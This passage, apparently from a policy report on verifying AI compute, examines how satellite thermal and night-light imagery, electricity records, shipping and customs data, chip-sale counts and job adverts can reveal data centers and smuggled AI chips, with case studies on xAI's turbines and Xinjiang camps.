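If waste heat really had this effect, analysts could look for working data centers in free, very coarse thermal images. The paper's data came from MODIS, a sensor on NASA satellites, and covered 2004 to 2024. MODIS pixels are about 1 km wide, but according to the paper, its data came from an enhanced version with 500 m pixels.

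Masley argues that the researchers mostly measured how much hotter buildings and pavement are than grass. He puts the difference at about 20 to 35 °C on a sunny day. A 500 m pixel covers 250,000 square meters. If a developer builds on a tenth of it and the new surfaces are 20 °C hotter than the old ones, the average for the pixel rises by 2 °C, even if the computers are never switched on. The paper did not compare data centers with new warehouses or supermarkets, which would have tested this explanation.

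Masley also calculates how much a data center's waste heat could warm the ground. If a 100-megawatt data center spread all its heat evenly over the roughly 8 million square meters of ground within 1.6 km, each square meter would receive 12.5 watts. Keeping the ground 1.5 °C warmer, the increase the paper reports at that distance, would take at least 15 watts per square meter. But most of the heat actually rises and blows away. He estimates that 2% to 5% of it reaches the ground, enough to warm it by 0.02 to 0.05 °C.

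Those percentages are his own estimate, and much of the conclusion depends on them, because 12.5 watts is close to 15. The calculation also assumes a 100-megawatt site. That is larger than most of the data centers in the study, but the same reasoning for a 1-gigawatt campus would give 0.2 to 0.5 °C, which is not negligible.

Masley's explanation doesn't account for the timing of the warming. In the paper's data, the temperature jumps just after a data center opens, but construction should cause a more gradual rise beforehand. He first suggested that builders add the roof and the parking lot near the end. Readers who knew more about architecture told him that a finished roof is often cooler than a construction site, so he withdrew the idea and called the graph "a deep mystery". The opening dates in the database may be imprecise. Waste heat doesn't explain the jump well either, because companies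 usually fill a data center with servers over months or years, and the average temperature in the graph levels off after about a month.

According to Masley, a later study measured temperatures downwind of data centers directly. It found slight warming very close to the buildings and almost none a little farther away. This supports his view that new buildings and pavement caused most of the warming in the satellite data. If he is right, a coarse thermal image can help an analyst notice new construction on a field, but it won't show whether the building is a data center or a supermarket.

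### The gas turbines in Memphis

Thermal images were more decisive in a dispute over how many gas turbines xAI was running at Colossus. A gas turbine's exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the surrounding air, so it is much easier to tell whether one is on than to judge how hard a chiller is working.

The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), which represents opponents of xAI's Memphis data center, describes how the project unfolded in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The city's chamber of commerce announced the data center on 5 June 2024, after months of private negotiations between xAI and local officials. The company soon began bringing in turbines to generate power on site. Nearby residents were the first to notice them. On 1 August, SELC asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits, and the department found none.

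In January 2025, xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines. On 31 March, a photographer working for SELC flew over the site and photographed 35. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported this as more than double the 15 that xAI had permission to operate, and the Federation of American Scientists also treats 15 as the legal limit at the time. According to SELC, the county had not yet approved the application, so xAI had no permit for any of the turbines.

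After SELC published the pictures, Memphis mayor Paul Young, speaking for xAI, said that only 15 of the turbines were running. SELC arranged a second flight, and thermal images taken on 24 April showed heat coming from 33 of the 35, according to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows*.

The thermal images are strong but not quite conclusive evidence against the mayor's figure. They come from a single flight some days after he spoke, and xAI could have started more turbines in between. A turbine also stays warm for a while after it stops. Neither seems likely to explain all 18 extra hot turbines.

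On 17 June, SELC gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organization. SELC says xAI then removed all the turbines that its permit application did not cover. On 2 July, the health department approved a permit for 15 turbines. It also decided that companies could run "temporary" turbines without a permit. SELC appealed, but in December the local air pollution board dismissed the appeal as moot.

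The US Environmental Protection Agency disagreed in January 2026, stating that even portable or temporary turbines need permits. By then xAI seemed to be keeping to the limit in Memphis, where the Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in a satellite image from 19 October 2025.

Residents found the turbines within about two months, but the public had no reliable count until the flight, nearly ten months after the announcement. The Federation notes that a sharp satellite image could also have provided the count. SELC also mentions a study, reported in *Time*, that used NASA data and found that nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant from burning fuel, rose by 3% after xAI arrived. A change that small could have other causes, and nobody could have used it to count the turbines.

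### The same dispute in Mississippi

In July 2025, an xAI affiliate bought a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from xAI's second Memphis data center, Colossus 2. That month, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the company's turbines at the site would not need air permits. It considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months.

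The NAACP says that xAI installed turbines between August and December. According to SELC, the first public sign that they were running came in November, when neighbors began to complain about noise. In February 2026, *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations* (Simon, 2026) presented thermal drone footage as evidence that xAI was running turbines there in breach of federal rules. The state approved a permit for 41 turbines in March.

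Counts of the Southaven turbines kept rising. In its April lawsuit, the NAACP said there were at least 27, able to generate at least 495 megawatts. Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) reported in July that xAI had installed 59 without federal clean air permits, citing communications between the company's representatives and regulators. By that month, according to Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, state regulators had counted 69 temporary turbines, and the plant had a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts.

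A count of turbines gives only a rough estimate of power. The NAACP's figures work out at about 18 megawatts per turbine, and the July figures at about 26. An analyst would need to identify the turbine models for a more accurate estimate.

xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, argued in court that it had relied on the state's advice. On 30 October 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's case. She agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but held that this did not bind the court and that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources, as Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports. Eleven days earlier, the court had rejected an attempt by the US Justice Department to end the case.

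The ruling lets the lawsuit proceed but does not decide it. The NAACP wants the court to order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The court also confirmed the NAACP's right to sue, according to Ireland (2026) in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*.

### Night-time lights at the Xinjiang camps

Visible light is another clue to activity. ASPI used night-time images to help find detention camps in Xinjiang, and two RAND Corporation researchers then used such images to study how the camps changed.

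Robinson and Mann (2021), in *Investigating the Growth of Detention Facilities in Xinjiang Using Nighttime Lighting*, started with the 380 suspected sites on ASPI's list. They used monthly, cloud-free images from January 2014 to May 2020, taken by VIIRS, a sensor on American weather satellites that can detect faint light at night. Each pixel is about 350 m wide, so a small camp fills less than one.

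The researchers resampled the images to 30 m pixels to separate the camps from their surroundings, although this added no detail. They averaged the light within 200 m, 500 m or 1 km of each site's center, and an algorithm chose the distance based on the site's size and what was nearby. Even the smallest circle has about the same area as one original pixel, so light from a neighboring factory or street could still affect the result.

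Monthly readings were noisy, so Robinson and Mann expressed each one relative to the site's brightness in January 2018 and smoothed the series with a ten-month moving average. They counted a period of growth only if the smoothed figure rose for at least six months in a row.

The number of sites getting brighter rose from 75 in January 2016 to 277 two years later, or from 20% to 73% of the list. Between 2016 and early 2019, 69% of the sites began a major period of growth. On average, these periods lasted 27 months and left the sites 370% brighter. The timing fits the other evidence of a construction campaign that began in 2016.

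The study is less convincing about individual sites. At one camp in Turpan prefecture, the smoothing moved the start of the growth period to a few months before the rapid increase in light. A camp in Ili prefecture had a large spike in brightness in early 2015, but satellite images show the authorities built most of the camp in early 2018. The first report also gives no matching figures for ordinary schools and factories in the region, which may have become brighter over the same years.

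A second report, *Have Any of Xinjiang's Detention Facilities Closed?* (2021), tested the Chinese government's claim that the program was largely over. Robinson and Mann sorted the sites by how their lighting had changed.

| Change in lighting, 2014 to 2020 | Sites |
|---|---|
| Sustained growth | 170 |
| Stable | 53 |
| Growth, then a partial decline | 106 |
| Growth, then a decline to about the original level | 51 |

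They concluded that the first three groups, 329 sites or 87% of the list, were probably still active. For the 53 stable sites, they relied on ASPI's judgment that these were working detention facilities and found nothing in the lighting to contradict it. The 87% is therefore better evidence that the buildings were in use than that they still held detainees, because a camp turned into a school or factory might have stayed just as bright.

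The researchers examined almost 400 daytime satellite images of the 51 sites that had gone nearly dark again. They looked for empty parking lots, overgrown gardens, uncleared snow and demolished buildings, and found good evidence of closure at only 11 sites. At one site in Ili, lighting fell throughout 2019 and early 2020, but an image from May 2020 shows three lines of people outside the main building. Building sites are often brightly lit, so a camp can become much darker because the construction crew has left.

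If Robinson and Mann read the daytime images correctly, treating every large fall in brightness as a closure would have overcounted closures almost fivefold. But the lights helped them choose which sites to examine, so they needed eight images per site for 51 sites rather than 380. RAND later studied night-time lighting at prisons and detention centers in Tibet (*What night-time lighting tells us about Tibet's prisons and detention centres*).

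This method would probably be less useful for a data center. RAND treats night-time light as a rough measure of electricity use, which makes sense for a camp lit by lamps and floodlights. In a data center, nearly all the electricity goes to computers and cooling, so a site could double its power use without adding any outdoor lights.

### When electricity records help

Electricity records can give megawatts more directly than any image can. In July 2024, the Memphis utility published an aerial picture of the first Colossus site with two substations marked. One could supply 8 megawatts, and the other, which the utility had not yet built, would supply 150. In a later image, the Federation of American Scientists saw a third substation about the same size as the second and inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts.

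The utility's statements support this. In May 2025, it said that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one, and had asked for another 150, to be supplied by a further substation then under construction. The statement came out before the Federation published its analysis, so this was not a blind test. The Federation also had a substation of known capacity next door to compare with, and size would be a weaker guide at a site without one.

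Grid records can also give early notice. Epoch AI uses announcements of new electricity demand reported in 2024 by MISO, the grid operator for much of the central United States. Many were for large data centers. A developer that needs hundreds of megawatts from the grid has to tell the utility before construction finishes, but outsiders learn of the request only if the utility or grid operator publishes it.

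Such records show how much power a customer has asked for or could draw, which may be well above what it uses. Permits for backup generators can help an analyst estimate a site's peak power, because owners often install enough generators to run the whole site at its peak. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers.

Grid data helps least when a company generates its own electricity. Gaffney explains that xAI brought turbines to Southaven, Mississippi, because the grid could not supply enough power in time. The private plant there now powers a data center in Tennessee. By July 2026, its capacity was nearly six times the 300 megawatts that the Memphis utility had planned to supply to the first Colossus site.

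## Shipping records, chip counts and job adverts

Outsiders counted the gas turbines at Southaven only after xAI had installed them. By then a manufacturer had sold them, a haulier had moved them and somebody had hired a crew to run them. Any of these steps can leave a record that an analyst can find without seeing the site.

### Ship signals, bills of lading and customs statistics

Ships broadcast their positions to avoid collisions. International rules require cargo ships of 300 gross tons or more on international voyages to carry a transmitter for the Automatic Identification System (AIS). The transmitter sends the ship's identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while the ship is moving. The crew enters the destination and the draft (how deep the hull sits in the water) by hand. Receivers on coasts and satellites pick up the signals, and tracking websites publish the data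 within minutes. The signals don't list the cargo or its owners, and a crew can switch the transmitter off or enter a false destination.

AIS signals are most useful for cargo that needs an unusual ship. A container ship may carry goods for thousands of customers, so its arrival reveals little. A large power transformer can weigh several hundred tons, and it may travel on a heavy-lift ship with only a few other items on board. AIS doesn't help track AI chips, which usually go by air.

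A shipping company issues a bill of lading when it takes charge of goods. The bill normally lists the sender, the recipient, the ports, the weight and a description of the cargo. The US government releases much of this information for goods arriving by sea, and data companies resell it, often within days or weeks of the ship's arrival. But importers can ask the government to withhold their names, and the American records leave out air freight. Many countries release nothing similar, although data companies sell customs records of individual shipments from some of them.

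Governments compile customs statistics from the declarations that importers and exporters file. They usually publish the totals monthly, by product and country, without naming companies. Analysts were already discussing Taiwan's April 2025 figures on 12 May, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics Bulletin December 2025* (2026) came out on 20 January. A cargo therefore appears in the published totals roughly two to seven weeks after it crosses the border.

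### From a cargo to a building

Suppose a bill of lading lists a 250-ton transformer for an unfamiliar company. The company's registered address may be a lawyer's office, so an analyst would look for land purchases, building permits or grid applications under the same name. A load that heavy can use only certain roads and bridges, which narrows the search around the port. The analyst would then look for a new object of the right size in satellite images of the candidate sites taken in the weeks after the ship unloaded. At 50 cm resolution, a transformer 10 m long is 20 pixels long.

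Matching a transformer in a shipping record to one in a satellite image would show where it went, but a steelworks and a data center might buy the same model. Machine tools can reveal more about a factory's purpose because many are made for particular work, but they are installed indoors, where satellite images can't confirm that they arrived.

The recipient named in a shipping record may be a middleman. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) uses trade data to trace six shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to two Chinese companies. One trail ran from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Etron Vietnam, and ended at Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. This gives an analyst a company to investigate, but it doesn't show where the chips are running. The six shipments were worth $642,060 in total, enough for perhaps a few dozen chips,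 which wouldn't require a new building.

C4ADS (2026), a research organization in Washington, found 50 such shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips as part of much larger contracts. These purchase records are better for locating chips because they name the user, but the 56 chips are too few to fill one of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets.

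Shipping papers can also be false. At Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026, Malaysian customs officers opened a shipment that the sender had declared as ordinary computer parts and found 72 servers containing AI chips worth about $13 million, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). This one shipment was worth nearly as much as all 50 that C4ADS found, and a search of cargo descriptions for Nvidia's name would have missed it.

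Equipment records have worked better for identifying the purpose of a known site than for discovering a new one. In November 2024, the Associated Press reported on a site near Leshan, in Sichuan province, where researchers at the Middlebury Institute had suspected that China was building a reactor to make material for nuclear weapons. Satellite images had shown construction at a nuclear site, but the researchers needed procurement documents to correct their guess about its purpose. These records of orders and contracts, rather than of cargo in transit, showed that the institute responsible for designing China's aircraft carriers had bought reactor equipment for a large surface warship. The researchers concluded that the site held a land-based prototype of a ship's reactor.

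### An importer with too few chips

Import records have also exposed a gap between what a company bought and what its buildings contained. Between 2023 and November 2025, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed imported hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, containing at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it counted about 86,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which takes these figures from a Bloomberg investigation, treats the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled to China.

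At the power per chip of Nvidia's 72-chip cabinets, 50,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts. If they were all running in one place, it should be a substantial data center. If a broker had split them into lots of 500, each lot would need less than a megawatt. They could also have been in a warehouse or between sites when Nvidia counted. Epoch AI considers it possible that none of them went to China.

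Nobody discovered a hidden site this way. Megaspeed was a known importer, and the second number was available only because Nvidia had access to the sites. An outside analyst could attempt a rougher comparison by estimating the capacity of a buyer's buildings from their cooling equipment and checking it against the buyer's imports.

A similar mismatch appears in the US case against employees of the server maker Supermicro, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company. According to the indictment, the front company did not have room to store or use everything it was buying. Epoch AI estimates that the servers contained about 80,000 chips, which would need more than 100 megawatts of power. If the buyer has no building of that size, the chips are probably somewhere else.

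### When two countries' figures disagree

The exports one country records to another should roughly match the imports the other records. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Smuggling would explain why the trade appears only in China's figures. An exporter in Malaysia has a reason to hide a restricted server, but reselling one inside China is legal, so the Chinese importer can declare it. Differences in how countries record trade could also explain part of the gap. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they believe the goods are going. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore could appear in China's figures for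 imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China.

A sudden rise in imports is harder to interpret. TrendForce relayed figures showing that Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of graphics chips in the first four months of 2025, more than in all of 2024. This prompted fears that companies were sending the chips on to China. But Malaysia's own data centers were also buying chips, and the import total would be the same either way.

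Epoch AI has since used customs records to estimate where computing capacity ends up. Its *AI chips* puts 72% of the capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An analyst can use these estimates to judge how much capacity to look for in each country, but not which town to search.

### Counting chips from the supply side

An analyst can start with the number of chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract those with known owners, instead of looking for data centers. This is practical because few companies make the chips and their parts. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced AI chips, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines.

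Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or deployed, using company revenue, prices, analysts' reports and news coverage. Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners using sellers' disclosures and reports of large purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 paper takes the following figures from that database.

| Owner | Million chips | Share |
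|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 | 78% |
| Chinese companies, as a group | 1.12 | 6% |
| Others, including smaller known companies | 3.36 | 17% |
| Total | about 20.2 | 100% |

They expect that further research could trace much of the last two groups, leaving "on the order of a million chips" unaccounted for. If every other chip is in a site that inspectors know about, a hidden cluster could hold at most about that many.

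Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents. When Epoch AI (2026) corrected its database in April, it described 1 million H100-equivalents as about 5% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 20 million. The number of physical chips would be lower, because a single newer Nvidia chip can match two or more H100s.

A million H100-equivalents is a loose limit, more than xAI owned at the end of 2025. That many chips would need around a gigawatt, using Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of about 10 megawatts for every 10,000. The chip count would be the same whether the chips were in one enormous campus or a hundred 10-megawatt buildings.

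The limit is also out of date. Epoch AI found that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a total of 20 million at the end of 2025 would have passed 40 million by the end of September 2026. If the unexplained share stayed the same, the limit would now be about two million. Google's chip supplier Broadcom shipped that much capacity in the third quarter of 2026.

### Why the limit is uncertain

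The unexplained million is small compared with the possible errors in the rest of the count. Epoch AI says most of its sales estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low. These errors should partly cancel out when added together, but an error of just 5% in the total would be as large as the unexplained million. Before its April correction, Epoch AI had overstated the "Other" category by about a million H100-equivalents because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the older figures, their 3.36 million should be about 2.4 million.

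Delivery times can also create a gap. Epoch AI generally counts a chip when the seller books the revenue, which can be weeks or months before the chip is running in a data center. When the stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, about 7% of it is less than a month old. In a stock of 20.2 million H100-equivalents, that is about 1.5 million that might still be in transit or waiting for installation.

Some chips wait much longer. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. If Nvidia has already booked them as sales, they count towards the world's computing capacity but aren't in any data center.

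A more serious problem is that an analyst can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If one of them moved chips to an undeclared site, the count of unexplained chips would not change, so the million is a limit only for someone outside the group of known owners. The count also leaves out rented chips, because Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company that owns them.

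This difference is especially large in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI's data to compare countries' computing clusters and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds. Chinese-language documents can fill some of the gap. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the commercial intelligence firm Strider and the American think tank SCSP, identified 207 AI data centers owned by Chinese organizations, 106 of them operating. The researchers looked for facilities that Chinese sources called an "intelligence computing center" or a "supercomputing center", then recorded addresses and computing capacity where they could. All 207 had been publicly announced, so the search gives little indication of how many unannounced sites exist.

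### Smuggling and resale

Epoch AI's list of chip owners generally shows who bought a chip from the seller or its partners. If that buyer resells the chip, the list may be wrong. Epoch AI therefore separately estimates the computing capacity that smugglers have taken into China in breach of American export controls.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways. The first adds up public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and corrects for undetected smuggling. The researchers assume that between 10% and 80% of smuggling has come to light, which alone would put the total between about 350,000 and 2.8 million. They also discount allegations that may be false, and their median estimate from this method is about 530,000.

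The second method multiplies the number of Chinese vendors selling restricted chips by the number each might sell in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use vendors. Its median estimate is about 700,000 chips. Some cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the similar results are not fully independent.

Combining the two methods gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate of more than 450,000 physical chips for 2024 and 2025, close to Epoch AI's figure of 466,000.

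Smuggling doesn't raise the world total of chips, but it does mean that a large share of the unexplained million may already be in China, and that some chips on a known company's books have moved elsewhere. Many smuggled chips are probably scattered, since one vendor described orders of 200 or 300 at a time. Buying 100,000 chips in lots of 250 would take 400 orders, and some of the sellers might talk. The alleged Supermicro scheme was much larger, so a well-connected buyer may not need hundreds of orders.

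Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties still prefer counting chips to searching for secret buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that developers will increasingly be able to link many data centers for one project, so finding only the largest buildings won't be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also treats satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements to methods such as monitoring devices and whistleblower programs.

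Some proposals would follow each chip from the factory, whereas Epoch AI has to reconstruct sales afterwards. A chip could, for example, prove roughly where it is by replying to servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is nearby. This would add rough locations to a count, but only for chips with the feature, and only if nobody could extract the secret key that a chip uses to identify itself.

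### What job adverts reveal

A builder can leave a project's name out of a job advert, but applicants need to know where the work is and what skills it requires. An advert for an electrician "near Abilene" gives an approximate location. An advert for technicians to work 12-hour rotating shifts and maintain chillers, diesel generators and high-voltage switchgear fits a data center, though a hospital might advertise for some of the same skills. Required experience with a particular machine tool or furnace may indicate what a factory makes. The start date helps show when the employer expects the relevant part of the site to be ready.

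A single job advert is weak evidence because a recruitment agency may leave out the employer's name, list the nearest city instead of the actual town, or repost the same vacancy for months. Several adverts for related trades in a small town are stronger evidence, particularly if no known employer there needs those trades. Data centers are harder to find this way because they need far fewer people to run than to build.

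There is little public evidence that job adverts have led outsiders to an unannounced factory, data center or weapons site. The police job adverts in Xinjiang, for example, did not reveal the location of any camp.

Adverts can also mislead. In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that social media adverts had offered young African women work-study places in Russia, in fields such as hospitality and catering. Some who accepted ended up assembling attack drones in the Alabuga industrial zone in Tatarstan. The plant was already publicly known, so the adverts did not expose it, and an analyst who took them literally would have looked for hotels and restaurants.

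Job changes might be more useful than adverts for finding a secret AI project. Two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would monitor where AI researchers work. If dozens of specialists left their jobs and stopped publishing, that could be a warning, although it would not show where their computers were.

### How early each record appears

The table compares the records for a large data center that takes 18 months to build. The timings are rough estimates based on the usual order of construction, since nobody appears to have measured them across many sites.

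| Record | When the recorded event usually happens | When outsiders can see the record |
|---|---|---|
| Order or tender for major equipment | Often before ground clearing | Immediately if the buyer publishes it, otherwise perhaps never |
| Adverts for construction workers | Shortly before or after clearing | The same day |
| Ship carrying transformers or turbines | Often 6 to 15 months after clearing | Within minutes |
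| Bill of lading for the same cargo | Often 6 to 15 months after clearing | Days or weeks later, in some countries |
| Adverts for operating staff | In the last several months | The same day |
| Chip imports in customs statistics | From the last few months onwards | Two to seven weeks later, as part of a national total |
| Chip sales in company accounts | From the last few months onwards | After the end of the quarter |

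A free satellite image can show cleared ground within days, so most cargo records arrive too late to give the first warning. They can still help identify a building while it is only a shell, if a shipment of transformers or chillers arrives before workers install the equipment outside. Orders placed before clearing begins could give more notice, but developers sometimes buy scarce equipment before they have chosen a site, and those orders can't show where they will build.

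The sequence is different when a company converts an existing building. At Southaven, the first turbines arrived within about two months of the old power plant's sale. A company that reuses a large warehouse may not clear any ground, and outsiders might see an advert for chiller technicians before any change in the satellite images.

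## False alarms and missed sites

The analysts who found the camps, the silo fields and most of the data centers had a lead that narrowed their search, such as a tender, a known building pattern or a news report. Without a lead, an analyst has to search everywhere. At ten seconds per screen of Sentinel-2 imagery, one person would need about a year of full-time work to look at all the land on Earth once.

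Software can do the same job in days and repeat it every few months, but it makes mistakes. A false alarm is a site the software flags by mistake. A missed site is a real example it fails to flag. Making the software stricter reduces false alarms but usually increases missed sites.

### How software searches satellite images

One approach is to give software a few examples and have it find places that look similar. Earth Index, a tool from the nonprofit Earth Genome, divides Sentinel-2 images into patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or 320 m on a side. A neural network converts each patch into a list of numbers, and patches that look alike get similar lists. The user clicks a few examples on a map, and the tool returns the patches whose lists are closest to those of the examples. Earth Genome opened the tool to everyone in April 2026.

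*Finding 5 billion chickens* (Boyda, 2024) describes using the system to map industrial chicken farms in six southeastern US states, where public records are patchy. The farms' long metal sheds are only a couple of pixels wide in Sentinel-2 images. Boyda trained a small model on 15,655 labeled examples from North Carolina, most of which Stanford University researchers had already prepared.

Boyda's first version kept flagging solar farms, which also consist of long parallel rows. The Stanford labels came from images taken between 2014 and 2016, when solar farms were rare, so the model had seen hardly any examples of them. It also flagged isolated box stores, stretches of highway and some pig farms. Boyda marked these mistakes on the map and retrained the model, adding only 242 examples. In a test on labeled farms in North Carolina, 94% of the final model's detections were right, and it found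 82% of the farms.

The North Carolina model produced many false alarms in Arkansas and Georgia, where the fields are larger and some have circular irrigation. Retraining it on a few hundred new examples removed most of them. An error rate measured in one region may therefore be wrong for another, and an analyst looking for undeclared sites abroad may have no confirmed local examples for retraining.

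In *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues from Microsoft, Planet and the Nature Conservancy searched the world for solar farms and wind turbines. They ran their models on a Planet mosaic from the second quarter of 2024, with pixels about 4.7 m wide at the equator. The mosaic contains nearly 14 trillion pixels, but running the models on it cost only about $280 to $2,000, excluding the images and the work of building the models. They found 86,410 solar installations and 375,197 turbines. To date each one, they ran the models on earlier mosaics of the same spot, back to late 2017, and recorded the quarter in which it first appeared.

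The number of false alarms grows with the amount of imagery searched. To reduce false alarms, the researchers collected mistakes and retrained their models on them, as Boyda did. For solar farms, the team also trained another model to throw out doubtful detections.

| Model | Detections that were right | Real examples found |
|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines, first version | 60% | 71% |
| Wind turbines, final version | 91% | 82% |
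| Solar installations, before the filter | 24% | 22% |
| Solar installations, after the filter | 51% | 20% |

The filter more than doubled the share of solar detections that were right, but it also led to a few more missed sites. The solar results are better when measured by area, since the final model found 80% of the area covered by panels. It was apparently much worse at outlining individual installations. The wind figures may be slightly too low because some of the test labels, which came from OpenStreetMap volunteers, were misplaced or out of date.

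The researchers also converted their detections into generating capacity and compared the results with official figures for each country. The pattern across countries matched closely, but the world total for solar was 575 gigawatts too low, so a search can reproduce the differences between countries and still miss a great deal in all of them. One likely reason for the shortfall is that the search covered only installations larger than 10,000 square meters, while the official figures include panels on houses.

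Another approach is to compare images of the same place on different dates. The Cipher Brief describes doing this with AlphaEarth, a Google DeepMind model that also turns images into lists of numbers. Subtracting a place's 2018 numbers from its 2024 numbers reveals construction. This method needs no examples of the target, so it could flag a building with an unfamiliar design, but it would also flag irrelevant construction, such as new supermarkets.

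Images can differ even when nothing on the ground has changed. A US research program called SMART tested construction-detection algorithms on more than 100,000 images, taken between 2014 and 2021 and covering about 90,000 square kilometers. Changes in the sun's angle, the air or the camera can cause errors in such software, according to an article carried by Space Today. At the end of the program's first phase, Anthony Hoogs of Kitware, one of the companies involved, said the problem was "certainly far from solved". Harvested fields can also look like cleared ground, so it helps to compare images from the same season, as Janosov does in *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers*.

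Chicken sheds and wind turbines are easier to detect than data centers because there are thousands of confirmed examples, and they look much the same everywhere. Epoch AI's database has 96 large data centers, mostly in the United States, so a model trained on them might learn what American data centers look like and do poorly in China.

A newer system works from documents instead of images. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (November 2026) trains a model on public disclosures about data centers to pick out those built for AI. The paper could label some sites as AI data centers, but it could not label the rest as ordinary ones, because a company may not have said what is inside. Without confirmed ordinary sites, the model's false alarms cannot be counted.

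The researchers instead looked at companies the model had not trained on and checked whether the sites it flagged were more likely than average to have public evidence of AI use. They describe the model as a screen, not a definite classifier. Their definition of an AI data center also includes sites that meet criteria the model learned, so some of its flags are correct by definition.

### Why most flags can be wrong

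A classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the sites it flags. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a country has a million large buildings, of which 1,000 are data centers. A classifier flags all 1,000 but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000, for 9,990 false alarms. The analyst gets a list of 10,990 buildings, and only 9% of them are data centers.

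| Other buildings wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 91% |

The odds are worse for someone looking for undeclared sites. If the owners have announced 990 of the 1,000 data centers, the analyst can cross those off the list. That leaves ten undeclared data centers among 10,000 flagged buildings, or one in a thousand.

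Boyda's chicken farm study shows why accuracy on a test set can't be assumed to hold for a map. His final model classified 98% of the patches in a validation set correctly. North Carolina contains about 1.4 million patches of that size, so a 2% error rate across the state would mean about 27,000 mistakes, more than the 16,372 detections he reported in all six states. The model must have had a much lower error rate in ordinary countryside, perhaps because the labeled set contained a larger share of difficult cases. But if farms were more common in the test set than in the countryside, fewer than 94% of the detections on the finished map are right.

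A list can still be very useful when 91% of its entries are false alarms. In the invented example, the classifier has reduced a million buildings to about 11,000, which one person could look through in a little over a week at Alison Killing's pace in Xinjiang. Her team's list of masked locations was much longer, but she could often recognize a camp from its walls and towers. If a sharp image of a flagged building shows only a flat roof, looking at it for longer won't help.

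Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining satellite images with electricity records, because a data center draws power steadily day and night while most commercial buildings use less at night. If the electricity test also wrongly flags 1% of ordinary buildings as data centers, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first classifier's, it would cut the 9,990 false alarms to about 100.

The two tests' errors are probably at least partly related. A bitcoin mine has outdoor cooling equipment and draws power steadily, so it could cause a false alarm on both. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, the US government has identified 137 such mines, with an estimated average capacity of 75 megawatts. Smelters, chip factories and paper mills also run around the clock. The electricity test also requires the utility's cooperation.

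### The cotton mill at al-Hasakah

Human experts can also raise a false alarm when they search many buildings for one that fits a pattern. The best-documented example is a textile factory in northeastern Syria that investigators at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suspected of being a uranium enrichment plant.

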